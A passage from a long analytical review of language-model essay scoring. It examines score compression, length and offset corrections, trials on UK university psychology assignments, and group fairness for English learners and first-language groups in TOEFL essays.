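The length term has a strong effect even on familiar questions. In the run described above, doubling the number of words raises s by 0.96, while an extra point from all three models raises it by only 0.57. An essay that received a 3 from every model would get roughly these corrected marks:

| Words | Under 160 | 160–260 | 260–500 | 500–800 | 800–1,600 |
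|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected mark | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

Essay length alone, with cut-points from 100 marked essays, reached a QWK of 0.688, higher than any of the 18 models without correction and higher than three models together with cut-points. One objection is that the correction copies the human raters' habit of giving longer essays higher marks, and that agreeing with the raters in this way does not make the marks more valid.

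Human marks in the sample had a rank correlation of 0.73 with essay length. According to *Empirical Analysis of the Effect of Context* (2025), the correlation in the original ASAP collection was about 0.70, and Perelman had already criticised it as a bias in 2014. But this correlation does not prove that raters reward length for its own sake. According to Ormerod's summary of the PERSUADE rubric, a high mark requires a well-developed point of view, appropriate evidence, clear organization and skilful language. Length is not on the list, but essays with more evidence and development will usually be longer. Word count may therefore be what Ellis Page called a "prox", a measurable stand-in for these qualities. Separating the two explanations would require essays that differ in length but not in quality, which ASAP 2.0 was not designed to provide.

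The language models' marks correlate less strongly with essay length than human marks do, but this is no evidence of better judgment. The median correlation with length in Rangel and Davalos's study was 0.42. Kucia and colleagues found 0.47 for Llama 3.1 70B, compared with 0.71 for human raters, and take this as a sign that the model keeps more strictly to the rubric. A simpler explanation is that models that rank essays poorly will have a weak correlation with anything that predicts human marks, including length. If a model's marks were just human marks with unrelated noise added, their correlation with length would be their correlation with human marks multiplied by the correlation between human marks and length. That gives 0.53 × 0.73, or 0.39, slightly below the observed 0.42.

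Rangel and Davalos accept that adding length partly imports the raters' behaviour, and they present the length baseline as a check on validity, not as a goal. They advise against using length as a scoring feature where marks have serious consequences, and they want researchers to publish a length baseline so that readers can see how far a model's agreement with raters exceeds it. For ordinary school use, they suggest that schools run a mid-sized model, have teachers mark a few dozen essays per question, use these to fit a combination of model mark and length, and send predicted extreme marks to a human.

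For high-stakes exams, this advice rules out the version of the correction that passes the 0.70 threshold. Without length, the correction reaches 0.621 with 100 marked essays and 0.643 with 400. Students could also learn to exploit the version that uses length. According to the table above, a student with a 400-word essay could gain a mark by padding it to a little over 500 words, provided the padding did not lower the models' marks.

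The same numbers weaken the claim that the models' problem is mainly one of scale. QWK rises by 0.183 from the uncorrected best model to the full correction. Averaging three models and setting cut-points contributes 0.046, and adding essay length contributes the other 0.137. Three-quarters of the improvement therefore comes from information about the essays that the models' marks had not captured.

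### Correcting only the offset

Kucia and colleagues recommend the simpler remedy of estimating a model's offset from a few human-marked essays and subtracting it. They calculated how many essays it takes to detect an offset, increasing the sample five essays at a time until a 95% confidence interval for the average error excluded zero. Across 20 combinations of model, prompt and data on ASAP 2.0, the median was 10 essays. The maximum was 1,460, for Llama 3.1 70B with the full rubric, because its offset was only −0.05.

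Detecting an offset is easier than measuring it. The published figures for Llama 3.1 70B imply that its errors on single essays have a standard deviation of about 0.86, so an offset estimated from ten essays would be uncertain by roughly half a point in either direction. Correcting the model's scores by that estimate could easily make them less accurate.

An accurate offset would not remove compression either. Llama 3.1 70B needs almost no offset, yet it still spreads its marks less than human raters do. Adding a constant to a harsher model's marks would help strong writers, but it would also raise the marks of weak essays, some of which already score too high. Kucia and colleagues do not test this correction or report errors separately for each mark.

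Sunkavalli tested corrections on 977 practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national secondary-school exam, which is scored from 0 to 1,000. Without correction, the typical error (root mean square) averaged 191 points across 12 models. Subtracting an offset reduced the error to 167 when the offset was estimated from 10 marked essays, and to 160 when it was estimated from 100. A straight-line correction based on 100 essays reduced it to 154, but Sunkavalli considers the difference between 154 and 160 too small to be sure of. Matching percentiles, which is close to how Rangel and Davalos first place their cut-points, did worse, at 178, because it followed the quirks of the 100 essays too closely.

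The offset correction still made a large difference to pass/fail decisions. With a pass threshold of 600 points, 56% of all essays passed according to the human marks but failed according to Amazon's Nova Lite, the harshest of the cheap models. An offset correction based on 100 essays reduced that share to 10%. But another 16% of essays now passed when they should have failed, so about a quarter of the decisions were still wrong. Most of the remaining error was disagreement about individual essays, as in Rangel and Davalos's results.

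### Showing the model marked essays

The other approach is to improve the marks before any correction, by giving the model example essays at each mark. For each trait, such as ideas or organization, the system in *MADRAG* finds a similar essay at each mark. One agent then argues for the new essay's strengths, another argues for its weaknesses, and a third uses the arguments and the examples to assign the mark.

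Where a human rater had given the lowest or highest possible mark, its developers also counted how often each version came within one point of it. The first of their two questions, both from the original ASAP collection, supplied 2,474 such cases, counting each trait of each essay separately:

| Version | Within one point of the extreme mark |
|---|---|
| One agent, no examples | 47.7% |
| One agent, with examples | 56.6% |
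| One agent per trait, no examples | 42.4% |
| One agent per trait, with examples | 75.3% |
| Full system, with debate and examples | 79.5% |

Examples helped in both settings, but far more when each trait had its own agent. The debate added only about four points and required two more model calls per trait. The full system came within one point of the top mark in 88.3% of cases and the single agent in 52.0%, but there were only 67 cases. The standard is also lenient, since a system that never gave the top mark could still meet it.

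*Identifying Limitations and Bias in ChatGPT Essay Scores* (Burleigh, Holmes and colleagues, 2025) reports a less encouraging test on ASAP 2.0. GPT-4o marked about 5,200 unpublished essays from the collection, using a prompt that included one example essay for each mark and the percentage of essays that had earned it. It still gave more 3s and 4s than the human raters did, and it gave no 6s. The study did not test GPT-4o without the examples, so they may still have reduced the compression. The percentages may even have increased it, since the prompt listed only 0.61% of essays as earning a 6.

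The two studies used examples differently. GPT-4o received the same six essays whatever the topic of the essay it was marking, and one of them was a 6 about exploring Venus. *MADRAG* chose examples that resembled the new essay and judged one trait at a time. That probably makes the comparison easier, but it requires a bank of marked essays that covers every mark. In a collection like ASAP 2.0, a school would have to mark about a hundred essays to find a single 6.

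## Three UK universities: compression that a linear correction did not remove

University work is harder for a zero-shot scorer than school essays are, because the texts are longer and the scale is finer. The marks also count towards a degree. UK universities are already trying such tools. *EduMark AI* (2025) mentions three parallel pilots of AI marking and feedback products run by Jisc, the sector's technology body. *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues, October 2026) tested three general language models on real degree work. All three compressed the marks severely. A linear correction restored the spread of the human marks but increased the average error.

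### The assignments and the scale

The 761 psychology assignments came from Cambridge (133), Manchester Metropolitan University (456) and Nottingham (172). According to Student Voice AI's *Cambridge AI marking study finds gaps in agreement with human grades* (2026), a company blog post, 125 volunteers wrote them between 2022 and 2025, about six assignments per student. Corsi and colleagues calculated their confidence intervals as if every assignment were independent, so the intervals are probably somewhat too narrow.

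UK universities mark out of 100 and group the marks into classes. A mark of 70 or more is a First, 60–69 an upper second (2:1), 50–59 a lower second (2:2), 40–49 a Third, and anything below 40 a fail. Markers can give only certain marks. In the 60s, for example, all three universities allow only 62, 65 and 68.

GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash marked the assignments in March 2026. Corsi and colleagues used a calibration set of 153 assignments to choose the best of 27 prompts for each model and to estimate corrections. They tested both on the other 608.

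### Errors by degree class

The slopes were 0.30 for Claude, 0.27 for Gemini and 0.25 for GPT, so a ten-point gap between two assignments shrank to about three points or less. The average error depended heavily on the human mark:

| Human mark | Below 50 | 50–59 | 60–64 | 65–69 | 70 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average error of machine marks | +11.6 | +2.9 | −1.7 | −3.9 | −11.9 |

With the average error for its band, an essay that earned 45 (a Third) would get a machine mark of about 57 (a lower second), and one that earned 75 (a First) would get about 63 (an upper second). The gap between them would shrink from 30 points to about 6.

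These errors would not cancel out over a whole degree, because a student who regularly writes First-class work would lose marks nearly every time. On the best-fit line for the models' combined marks, the average machine mark reaches 70 only for work that humans marked 97. Individual marks vary around that line, so some work that humans gave a First still gets one.

At Manchester Met, the models put between 34% and 37% of assignments in the same class as the human markers. Giving every assignment a 65 would have put 36% in the same class. At Nottingham, Claude and GPT had a typical error (root mean square) of 7.6 points, while giving everyone the average human mark would have produced an error of 7.0.

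### Consistent marks, shared errors

Corsi and colleagues had each model mark 165 of the assignments five times. The next table shows how stable the results were and how closely each model agreed with human markers on the test set.

| Model | Same class on all five runs | Same class as the human mark |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 98.2% | 42.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 99.4% | 44.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.7% | 42.3% |

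Gemini was almost perfectly reliable, yet it put more than half the assignments in a different class from the one human markers gave. A student who appealed and had Gemini mark the essay again would almost certainly get the same mark, whether or not the first one was fair. GPT's lower stability could cause a different problem, because staff and students may object to it. OpRaise's *AI in University Assessment*, an earlier report from the same project, found in focus groups that they tolerate variation between human markers but find it less acceptable in AI systems.

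Averaging the three models' marks would have limited benefit because their errors were often similar. All three erred in the same direction on 63.4% of assignments, compared with the 18.8% expected from independent errors. Compression explains much of this, since all the models under-mark Firsts and over-mark Thirds. But their errors still correlated at 0.74 to 0.78 among assignments with the same human mark.

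The correlation between the models' errors is harder to interpret than Corsi and colleagues suggest. If a human marker was too generous to an essay, three accurate models would all mark it lower and so appear to make the same error. The correlation shows that the models respond to something the human mark does not reflect, which could be a bias the models share or a real quality of the essay that the marker missed.

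Their analysis of the writing gives some support to the first explanation. Longer sentences and harder reading levels were associated with higher machine marks but had no detectable relationship to human marks. Measurable features of the text, together with the university, explained 38.5% of the variation in the combined machine marks and only 11.1% of the variation in human marks. Part of that difference is expected, because averaging three models removes noise that a single human mark still contains, but the same factors still explained at least 32% of the variation in each model's marks alone.

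Averaging the three models gained little. Compared with the best single model, a weighted average changed QWK by −0.002 at Cambridge, +0.010 at Manchester Met and +0.011 at Nottingham, and none of these differences was statistically reliable. The best model varied between universities, so the one advantage of averaging is that a university does not have to guess which model will suit it best.

Agreement between models is not a sign that a mark is right. The models' marks agreed most closely with each other at Manchester Met, where they agreed least with the human marks. A university that used a second model to check the first would often get the same compressed mark again.

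### Telling the models not to compress

The simplest remedy is to ask the model not to compress its marks. Some of the 27 prompts included a warning that language models tend to squeeze marks into a narrow middle range, and an instruction to use the full scale where the evidence justified it. Corsi and colleagues compared these prompts with otherwise identical ones. The warning did not reduce any model's average error, and it increased Claude's by 0.21 points. It also slightly lowered Claude's and GPT's marks, which were already too low. GPT's best prompt included the warning, but GPT still had the lowest slope of the three models.

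The comparison covers only the size and direction of the errors, so the warning may have widened the spread of marks slightly without giving the highest and lowest marks to the right essays. If the model's marks do not separate First-class essays from the rest, prompting it to award more Firsts will do little to make them more accurate.

Telling the models what percentage of earlier work had fallen in each class worked better. It cut the average error by nearly half a point for Claude and Gemini, but it did not improve GPT's accuracy and lowered its marks by a further 0.9 points. Giving the models the university's full rubric helped none of them and raised Gemini's error by 1.26 points. Kucia and colleagues found the opposite with Llama 3.1 70B on school essays. Advice about prompts therefore seems to apply only to the model and the kind of work it was tested on.

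### Shifting and stretching the marks

Corsi and colleagues then tried two post-hoc corrections. The simpler one adds a constant to every mark. Claude's marks in the calibration set were 3.9 points too low on average. Adding 3.9 to its test marks raised QWK from 0.393 to 0.459 and cut the mean absolute error from 7.39 to 6.71 points. For GPT and the weighted average, a similar shift reduced the error by about 0.37 points. Gemini's offset was smaller, and correcting it brought no reliable improvement.

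The other correction also stretches the marks so that their mean and spread match those of the human marks in the calibration set. This raised Claude's QWK further, to 0.491, but also raised its mean absolute error to 7.58, slightly worse than with no correction.

This trade-off follows from the algebra for a scorer that ranks work poorly. Claude's rank correlation with the human marks was 0.485. If the Pearson correlation was similar, minimising squared error would have meant compressing Claude's marks by about another fifth, but the linear correction stretched them.

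The linear correction also left much of the compression in place. Stretching Claude's marks to match the human spread would have raised its slope only from 0.30 to about 0.49, because the slope equals the correlation when the spreads are equal. A slope of 1 would require stretching the original marks by a factor of 3.3, which would give them twice the human spread.

The published averages and slope give a rough estimate of how each version of Claude's marks would affect particular students. The figures for Firsts also assume that the marks follow a bell curve.

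| | Uncorrected | Shifted | Shifted and stretched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average for work humans marked 35 | 51 | 55 | 50 |
| Average for work humans marked 45 | 54 | 58 | 54 |
| Average for work humans marked 75 | 63 | 67 | 69 |
| Human Firsts that also get a machine First | 13% | 33% | 48% |
| Machine Firsts that humans also marked as Firsts | 65% | 54% | 48% |

The shift helps strong students but makes weak students' marks less accurate, because those marks were already too high. Stretching reverses that loss of accuracy and identifies more of the Firsts, but about half of the Firsts it awards would go to work that the human markers put in a lower class.

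A small calibration set can also miss part of the mark range. Cambridge's had only 27 assignments, with human marks from 52 to 84, and all five of the university's Thirds were in the test set. A correction based on those 27 assignments therefore uses no data on how the models mark Thirds.

### Ranking, classifying and passing

The choice between these corrections does not matter when ranking students within one cohort, for instance to award a prize, because neither changes the order. A rank correlation of 0.485 is in any case too weak to pick out the best essay.

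The shift is the better choice for an informal estimate of a student's mark on a draft, since it gives the smallest average error. The student should know that the estimate will probably be too low for excellent work and too high for poor work.

The choice is less clear for classifying degrees. A university would prefer the stretched marks if it wants the overall share of Firsts to look normal, or if it thinks denying a deserved First is much worse than awarding an undeserved one. But a realistic share of Firsts can be falsely reassuring when half of them go to the wrong assignments. Neither set of marks is accurate enough to decide a student's degree class.

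The shift does most harm at the pass mark. Under the same assumptions, Claude would fail about 2% of essays that humans marked 35 if its marks were uncorrected, fewer than 1% if they were shifted, and about 14% if they were stretched. Even with stretching, it would pass about six in seven of these failing essays. The percentages are uncertain because failing work was rare and came only from Manchester Met, but all three are so low that a human should decide who fails.

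ai@cam's *AI not yet good enough to mark university essays* (2026), the announcement of the OpRaise report, suggests using AI as a "second pair of eyes", with large gaps between human and machine marks prompting a second human reading. Compression complicates this. If a gap of ten points triggers a review, a typical First will trigger one even when its mark is right, while an essay that deserved 52 but got 62 may pass unnoticed because the machine also gives it about 60. A better check would compare the machine mark with the average machine mark for essays with that human mark, and send the unusual ones for review.

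Besides accuracy, student opposition is an obstacle to AI marking. Some students in OpRaise's focus groups said they would feel "cheated" if AI marked their work, and Wonkhe's *AI marking could cost universities their get out of jail free card* (2026) describes students as usually "vehemently opposed" to academics using AI in marking. Having a human set the final mark answers part of this objection, provided that person reads the work.

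### How reliable are the human marks?

Each assignment had one official mark, which the university had moderated (checked for consistency with its standards). Without a second independent mark, Corsi and colleagues could not calculate how closely two humans would have agreed on this work, so they cite older studies. In a 1997 study of a psychology degree, correlations between first and second markers' marks ranged from 0.47 to 0.93 on compulsory units and were lower on optional units. In a 1990 study, pairs of examiners marked university exam answers without seeing each other's marks, and the correlations between their marks ranged from 0.47 to 0.72.

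The best single model at Cambridge, GPT, had a rank correlation of 0.67 with the human marks, well within those ranges. The best models at Manchester Met (0.43) and Nottingham (0.46) fell just below them. Ranges that wide are a weak benchmark, because a model could match human markers on one unit and be far worse than them on another.

The range also affects how much of the compression is due to the models. By those correlations, a second human whose marks were as spread out as the official ones would have had a slope between 0.47 and 0.93. The combined machine marks had a slope of 0.27, so they were more compressed than a second marker's would be even at the bottom of that range. Nearly three-quarters of their shortfall from 1 would also appear with a second human if the human slope were 0.47, but only a tenth if it were 0.93. The official marks had been moderated, which probably makes them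 more reliable than one marker's first judgment and means that more of the compression is due to the models.

A few hundred assignments, each with two independent marks, would make this estimate much more precise. Researchers could also use them to separate the models' errors from the markers' with PRMSE, the measure that Loukina and colleagues recommend.

### Why agreement differed between universities

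The best QWK was 0.616 at Cambridge, 0.420 at Nottingham and 0.345 at Manchester Met. Compression accounts for some of the difference, because the models are most accurate for work marked in the 60s, which made up 53% of the Cambridge test assignments but only 36% of those from Manchester Met.

The average error was 3.1 points larger at Manchester Met than at Cambridge. Corsi and colleagues attributed 0.4 points of that gap to differences in the share of work in each class, and the other 2.7 to larger errors within the same classes. For work in the 60s, for example, the average error was 5.4 points at Manchester Met and 2.4 at Cambridge.

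The study cannot show what caused these larger errors, because the universities supplied different kinds of work. Cambridge's consisted entirely of exam essays, which Student Voice AI says students wrote under supervision. Manchester Met's was coursework, including research reports, case studies and reflective pieces, and Nottingham's was a mixture. Within Manchester Met, the type of assignment made no reliable difference to the size of the errors but affected their direction. The models marked research reports 6.0 points too low on average and coursework essays only 1.4 points too low. A single offset for the whole university would therefore under-correct the reports and over-correct the essays.

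Less consistent human marking at Manchester Met would also have produced larger errors within every class, and one mark per assignment is too few to rule this out. Corsi and colleagues conclude that a university should test a model on its own assignments and repeat the test when the model changes. Their results support that advice whichever explanation is right, because good agreement at Cambridge would have been a poor guide to agreement at Manchester Met.

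### A study in which the models marked higher

In August 2026, Times Higher Education's *AI tends to mark students' essays higher than humans* reported what looks like the opposite result. The article was based on *Can GenAI be trained to mimic human markers of extended written assignments* (Kay, Rutherford and colleagues, 2026), which used ChatGPT to mark 50 first-year bioscience essays, chosen from a pool of 450 to cover a wide range of marks. GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 Instant each marked the essays under four sets of instructions.

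The average human mark was 66.1. Seven of the eight combinations averaged higher, by up to 7.3 points, although one of these differences was too small to be statistically reliable. The eighth averaged 3.6 points lower. GPT-5.1 Instant produced both extremes with the same rubric. It marked too low when given only the essay and the rubric, and too high when given the essays one after another in a single chat. An offset estimated under one procedure could therefore make the marks worse under the other.

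Compression appeared in all eight combinations. Using a statistical model fitted to the results, Kay and colleagues estimated that the scoring models would give essays that humans marked 50 about 16 points more, and essays marked 80 about 13 points less. Both would therefore score 66 or 67, an even flatter pattern than in the psychology assignments. Both studies found compression, although their offsets differed. The same was true of the 18 open-weight models that Rangel and Davalos tested on school essays.

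Times Higher Education also mentions a difference of 40 marks on one essay, but that was for organisation, one of the seven marking criteria. The largest difference in overall marks was 24 points.

Kay and colleagues also gave ChatGPT human marks to learn from, in some cases with the markers' feedback. This brought a few of its average marks closer to the human averages, but its marks were still more compressed than when it used the rubric alone. The examples that *MADRAG* matched to each school essay helped more.

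Models may do better on more constrained questions. In *LLM-as-Judge in Education* (2026), GPT-5 marked answers to syllabus-based questions, and its marks had a concordance of 0.81 with a human marker's. Like QWK, this measure penalises both offset and compression. The result for Claude Opus 5.5 in Rangel and Davalos's small test suggests that newer models may also do better on essays.

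## English learners' essays: when compression falls unevenly on groups

Compression also shifts a group's average mark when its human average differs from everyone else's, as it does for students still learning English. *Can Language Models Guess Your Identity?* (Kwako and Ormerod, 2024) reports that in PERSUADE, the collection of US school essays on which ASAP 2.0 builds, human raters gave English learners an average of 2.69 on a scale from 1 to 6, and other students 3.35.

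### How compression moves group averages

Suppose a scorer with a slope of 0.64, as in the worked example, pulls every mark towards the overall average of 3.29 and treats all writers alike. The group averages become

learners: 3.29 + 0.64 × (2.69 − 3.29) = 2.91

other students: 3.29 + 0.64 × (3.35 − 3.29) = 3.33

English learners gain 0.22 points on average. Other students lose only 0.02, because they make up about nine-tenths of the total and their average was already close to the centre. The gap between the groups shrinks from 0.66 to 0.42 points, so a school district that used these marks to check whether learners were catching up would see less than two-thirds of the real gap.

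Loukina, Madnani and Zechner (2019), in *The many dimensions of algorithmic fairness in educational applications*, produced uneven compression across language groups with a simulated scorer that had no information about anyone's first language. They took human marks from 1 to 4 for spoken English, added random noise, and used regression to predict the original marks from the noisy ones. The predictions correlated with the human marks at 0.83. The average for German speakers, which was the highest under human marking, fell from 3.35 to 3.16, while the average for Japanese speakers, which was the lowest, rose. Both shifts exceeded ETS's limit of 0.10 for a group's standardized mean difference.

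The least-squares rule predicts the German result exactly. A correlation of 0.83 gives a slope of 0.69, and the average over all six languages was 2.755, so German speakers should average 2.755 + 0.69 × (3.35 − 2.755), or 3.16. When Loukina and colleagues compared samples with the same mix of human marks in every group, the differences almost disappeared. They argue that developers who see such a result should make the scorer more accurate, especially at the ends of the scale, instead of looking for something unusual in how it scores German speakers.

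### Equal essays, unequal marks

A scorer that treats all writers alike gives the same average mark to learners and other students whose essays earned the same human mark. This changes if the scorer can recognise learners' essays from their wording. The smallest squared error then comes from pulling each essay towards the average of its own group. If the slope within each group is still 0.64, the two scorers compare like this:

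| | Human raters | Scorer that ignores group | Scorer that recognises group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learners' average | 2.69 | 2.91 | 2.69 |
| Other students' average | 3.35 | 3.33 | 3.35 |
| Learners' essays that humans marked 5 | 5 | 4.38 | 4.17 |
| Other students' essays that humans marked 5 | 5 | 4.38 | 4.41 |

The scorer that recognises groups gets both groups' average scores right, but it gives a strong English learner 0.24 points less than another student with the same human mark. It would still pass a check on group averages, while the scorer that ignores group would fail.

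*The Implicit Fairness Criterion of Unconstrained Learning* (Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt) shows that in many settings ordinary training produces scores that are calibrated by group, so a given machine mark corresponds to the same expected outcome in every group. As the predictions get closer to the best possible, they depart further from the rule that people with equal outcomes should get equal scores. This conflict between definitions of fairness is old. *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2018) reports that researchers in education and hiring have proposed formal definitions for more than half a century, and that some are the same as those now used in machine learning.

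### Can a scorer recognise a learner's essay?

Kwako and Ormerod fine-tuned XLNet, a network that can read long essays, on PERSUADE to predict human marks. They then froze it and trained a simple linear layer to predict each writer's group from the features it used for scoring. They measured success with kappa, which has the same scale as QWK. For English learners, kappa was 0.33 or lower on every essay question except one about distance learning, where it reached 0.75. The features therefore usually contained a weak signal of group membership, though this does not prove that the scorer used it.

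They also compared students with equal human marks. English learners' machine marks were 0.10 standard deviations lower than other students', but the difference was not statistically significant. Girls scored 0.06 higher than boys and Black students 0.07 lower than White students, and both differences were significant.

Random error in the human marks could account for most of this gap. High marks are rarer among learners, so a learner's 5 is more likely than another student's to be too generous. If the published human–human agreement of 0.745 is used as the reliability, Kelley's formula gives an expected true score of 4.41 for a learner whose essay was marked 5 and 4.58 for another student. A scorer that gave every essay its true score would mark learners 0.17 points, or 0.14 standard deviations, lower at the same human mark. If each published mark combines two raters' judgments, the gap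 would be about 0.08 standard deviations. The observed gap of 0.10 lies between these two figures, so it is poor evidence that XLNet treats learners unfairly.

### Very large group differences in one study

Ormerod reports much larger figures for a scorer trained on the same collection. The study tagged the parts of the argument and any language errors in each essay, then had a fine-tuned network score it. The SMD for English learners was −0.59 without tags and −0.54 with both kinds of tag. Taken at face value, the scorer marked learners more than half a standard deviation too low, over five times the ETS limit for groups, whereas compression would have raised their marks.

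These SMDs may not measure machine error at all. The next table compares the results without tags to the difference between each group's average human score and the overall average human score, calculated from Kwako and Ormerod's figures for the whole collection.

| Group | Published SMD | Human average relative to all students, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| English learners | −0.59 | −0.54 |
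| Students with an identified disability | −0.51 | −0.51 |
| Economically disadvantaged students | −0.36 | −0.29 |
| Hispanic or Latino students | −0.25 | −0.20 |
| Black students | −0.17 | −0.17 |
| White students | +0.09 | +0.09 |
| Asian and Pacific Islander students | +0.44 | +0.05 |

Most of the pairs nearly match. One explanation is that the calculation compared each group's machine marks with the human marks of all students instead of that group's own. The figures for Asian and Pacific Islander students do not fit this explanation, so it remains a guess. If it is right, the change from −0.59 to −0.54 means that the machine averages of English learners and other students moved slightly closer together, not that the machine made smaller errors.

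Another scorer trained on PERSUADE essays had no such gaps. *On the Representation of Racial and Ethnic Subgroups in AI-Generated Texts* (Badola, Zhang and Li, 2026), an ETS study, found that the scorer marked all five racial and ethnic groups compared too high by about the same amount, with SMDs between 0.15 and 0.18. Adding essays written by GPT-4 or GPT-4o to the training data reduced the SMD for every group, including White students, although none of the added essays imitated White writers. The extra essays therefore seem to have removed an offset shared by all groups, which subtracting a constant from every score would also have done.

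### First language in TOEFL essays

*TOEFL11* allows a finer comparison because it has 1,100 essays from speakers of each of 11 languages. In *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring*, Gayed tested a version of Google's Gemma 3 fine-tuned on 480 marked essays answering two other questions. This model, which put too many TOEFL essays in the middle band, put only 8.5% in the low band, whereas ETS put 11.0% there.

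Gayed then compared the model's marks for essays that ETS had put in the same band. The offset in this table is how far a language group's average lies above or below the average for the band, in standard deviations:

| First language | Offset | Medium essays in the right band | High essays in the right band |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | +0.55 | 63.6% | 85.6% |
| French | +0.32 | 76.4% | 79.3% |
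| Spanish | +0.11 | 84.2% | 75.1% |
| Chinese | −0.23 | 89.4% | 57.5% |
| Korean | −0.34 | 88.5% | 57.7% |
| Japanese | −0.34 | 91.9% | 51.6% |

Compression and the language offset both lower the marks of strong Japanese writers, and the model put nearly half of their high-band essays in the middle band. For weak Japanese writers, compression raises the mark while the offset lowers it. The model moved 34% of low-band essays by East Asian writers up a band, compared with 52% of those by speakers of German, French, Italian and Spanish. These differences are not visible in overall accuracy, which was 79.1% for Japanese and 76.5% for German.

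The number of training essays from each language group does not explain the offsets. Korean and Spanish speakers wrote almost the same number, 56 and 52, but their offsets have opposite signs. Chinese speakers wrote the most, 83, and were still marked low.

The offsets could partly reflect real differences in writing. ETS put 61.2% of the German speakers' essays in the high band and only 17.1% of the Japanese speakers', so the German speakers' medium essays were probably nearer the top of the medium band than the Japanese speakers'. Gayed concludes that the public data are not enough to separate this from bias, because they contain only the bands, not the original marks.

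If marks follow a bell curve, the shares in each band suggest that medium essays by speakers of the four European languages would really average roughly 0.1 points more than those by East Asian writers. The model's gap was 0.33 points, so the width of the bands probably explains less than a third of it. Rater error would explain some of the rest.

The direction of such offsets also depends on the scorer. The Hechinger Report notes that e-rater tended to mark TOEFL essays from Korea, China, Taiwan and Hong Kong too high. *Evaluating LLM-Based Automated Essay Scoring* (Huang and Wilson, 2025) found that marks from both a traditional scorer and language models differed from human marks for English learners, and that the traditional scorer had larger overall gaps.

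### Training a scorer to match essays across groups

In *Mitigating Bias in Automated Essay Scoring for ESL Learners via Contrastive Learning*, Fan and Yun (2026) tried to remove a gap of this kind during training. They combined about 24,300 essays from ASAP 2.0, about 3,300 of them by English learners, with about 6,500 from ELLIPSE, all by learners. They rescaled the human marks to a range of 0 to 1, trained on 80% of the essays and tested on the rest. Their baseline was DeBERTa, fine-tuned to minimise squared error.

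Among essays with a human mark above 0.8, the baseline under-marked English learners by 0.103 more than native speakers, or about half a point on a scale from 1 to 6. RoBERTa, an older network, had a gap of 0.203. Fan and Yun call this difference between the groups "score compression bias", but compression alone would lower both groups' marks equally at a given human mark.

Their remedy works on the network's internal representation, in which each essay is a point in space. For every essay, they pick a match from the other group whose human mark is within 0.02, and a mismatch from either group whose mark differs by more than 0.20. Training then reduces

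loss = max(0, distance to match − distance to mismatch + 1)

The loss reaches zero once the mismatch is at least one unit further away than the match. This pushes the network to place essays by quality rather than by signs of the writer's first language. After training the network on about 34,000 such triplets, Fan and Yun attach a new output layer and train it to predict marks.

| Method | QWK | Gap on strong essays |
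|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.728 | 0.103 |
| Extra weight on learners' essays | 0.732 | 0.094 |
| Penalty for features that reveal the group | 0.701 | 0.071 |
| Matched essays, in one direction only | 0.741 | 0.081 |
| Matched essays, in both directions | 0.756 | 0.062 |

The full method cut the gap by about 40% and raised QWK. But it also made marks about 0.03 too low overall, or 0.15 points on a six-point scale. Fan and Yun suggest a post-hoc correction.

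The cause of the original gap is less clear. The two collections have separate raters and scales, and a top mark in ELLIPSE, where every writer is a learner, may not mean the same quality as a 6 in ASAP 2.0. If the marks were rescaled in the usual way, the only ASAP 2.0 essays above 0.8 would be those marked 6. These make up about 0.9% of that collection, so the test set would contain around 44 of them. Fan and Yun count 731 strong essays in all, and nearly all the rest would come from ELLIPSE. Their counts do not fit this rescaling exactly, so the true mix is uncertain, but much of the gap may come from a difference between the collections. Repeating the comparison within ASAP 2.0 would show how much.

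Fan and Yun also examined 214 learner essays that the baseline had under-marked and the new method raised by more than 0.05. These essays averaged 21.8 words per sentence, compared with 16.2 for all learners, and had more subordinate clauses. They contained 4.2 grammatical errors per 100 words, fewer than the 5.8 for all learners but twice the 2.1 for native speakers. Fan and Yun conclude that the baseline had penalized complex sentences as if they were errors. But compression lowers the scores of strong essays, so the under-marked essays are mostly strong, and strong essays tend to have longer sentences. A fairer test would compare them with equally strong learner essays that the baseline marked correctly.

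### One correction, separate corrections or different training

A single correction for all students gives essays with the same machine output the same mark, whoever wrote them. Its effect on groups depends on whether the scorer distinguishes English learners from other students. In the worked example, stretching marks to the human spread, which is roughly what Score Alignment aims to do, multiplies their distance from the overall average by 1.25. If the scorer doesn't distinguish the groups, learners' average moves from 2.91 to 2.81, closer to the human average of 2.69. If it does, their average falls from 2.69 to 2.54, and the gap between learners and equally strong other students grows from 0.24 to 0.30 points. A testing company should therefore compare the groups at each human mark before stretching the machine's marks.

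Correcting each group's marks separately can serve either of two aims. The first is to make each group's average machine mark equal its average human mark. With the scorer that ignores group, this would subtract 0.22 points from every learner's mark, so learners would get lower marks than other students for equal work. The second aim is to give essays with the same human mark the same machine mark on average, regardless of group. With the scorer that recognises group, this would add 0.24 points to learners' marks and leave their average too high. Meeting both aims would require a slope of 1 within each group, and stretching the marks that far makes individual marks less accurate.

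Loukina and colleagues measured this conflict on a real engine for spoken English. They calculated how much of the variation in its errors was associated with first language, both overall and among answers with equal human marks:

| Engine | Correlation with human marks | Overall | At equal human marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model with 77 features | 0.71 | 1.7% | 6.2% |
| A separate model for each language | 0.72 | none detected | 13.5% |
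| One model with the 34 features least tied to language | 0.67 | 4.5% | 3.0% |

Separate models removed the overall differences but more than doubled the differences between equally proficient speakers. Loukina and colleagues consider such a result unacceptable in a high-stakes international test. They say equal overall accuracy might matter more if each country used the system separately and nobody compared scores between countries.

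The main objection to any separate correction is that two identical essays can get different marks because of who wrote them. The groups are also crude, so a student who stops being classed as a learner in June would have the same essay marked differently in July, and an applicant could gain by declaring another first language. In the US, the Civil Rights Act of 1991 already bars adjusting scores or using different cut-off scores on employment tests according to race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The rule does not cover school exams, but first language is closely tied to national origin, so a testing company could expect a legal challenge.

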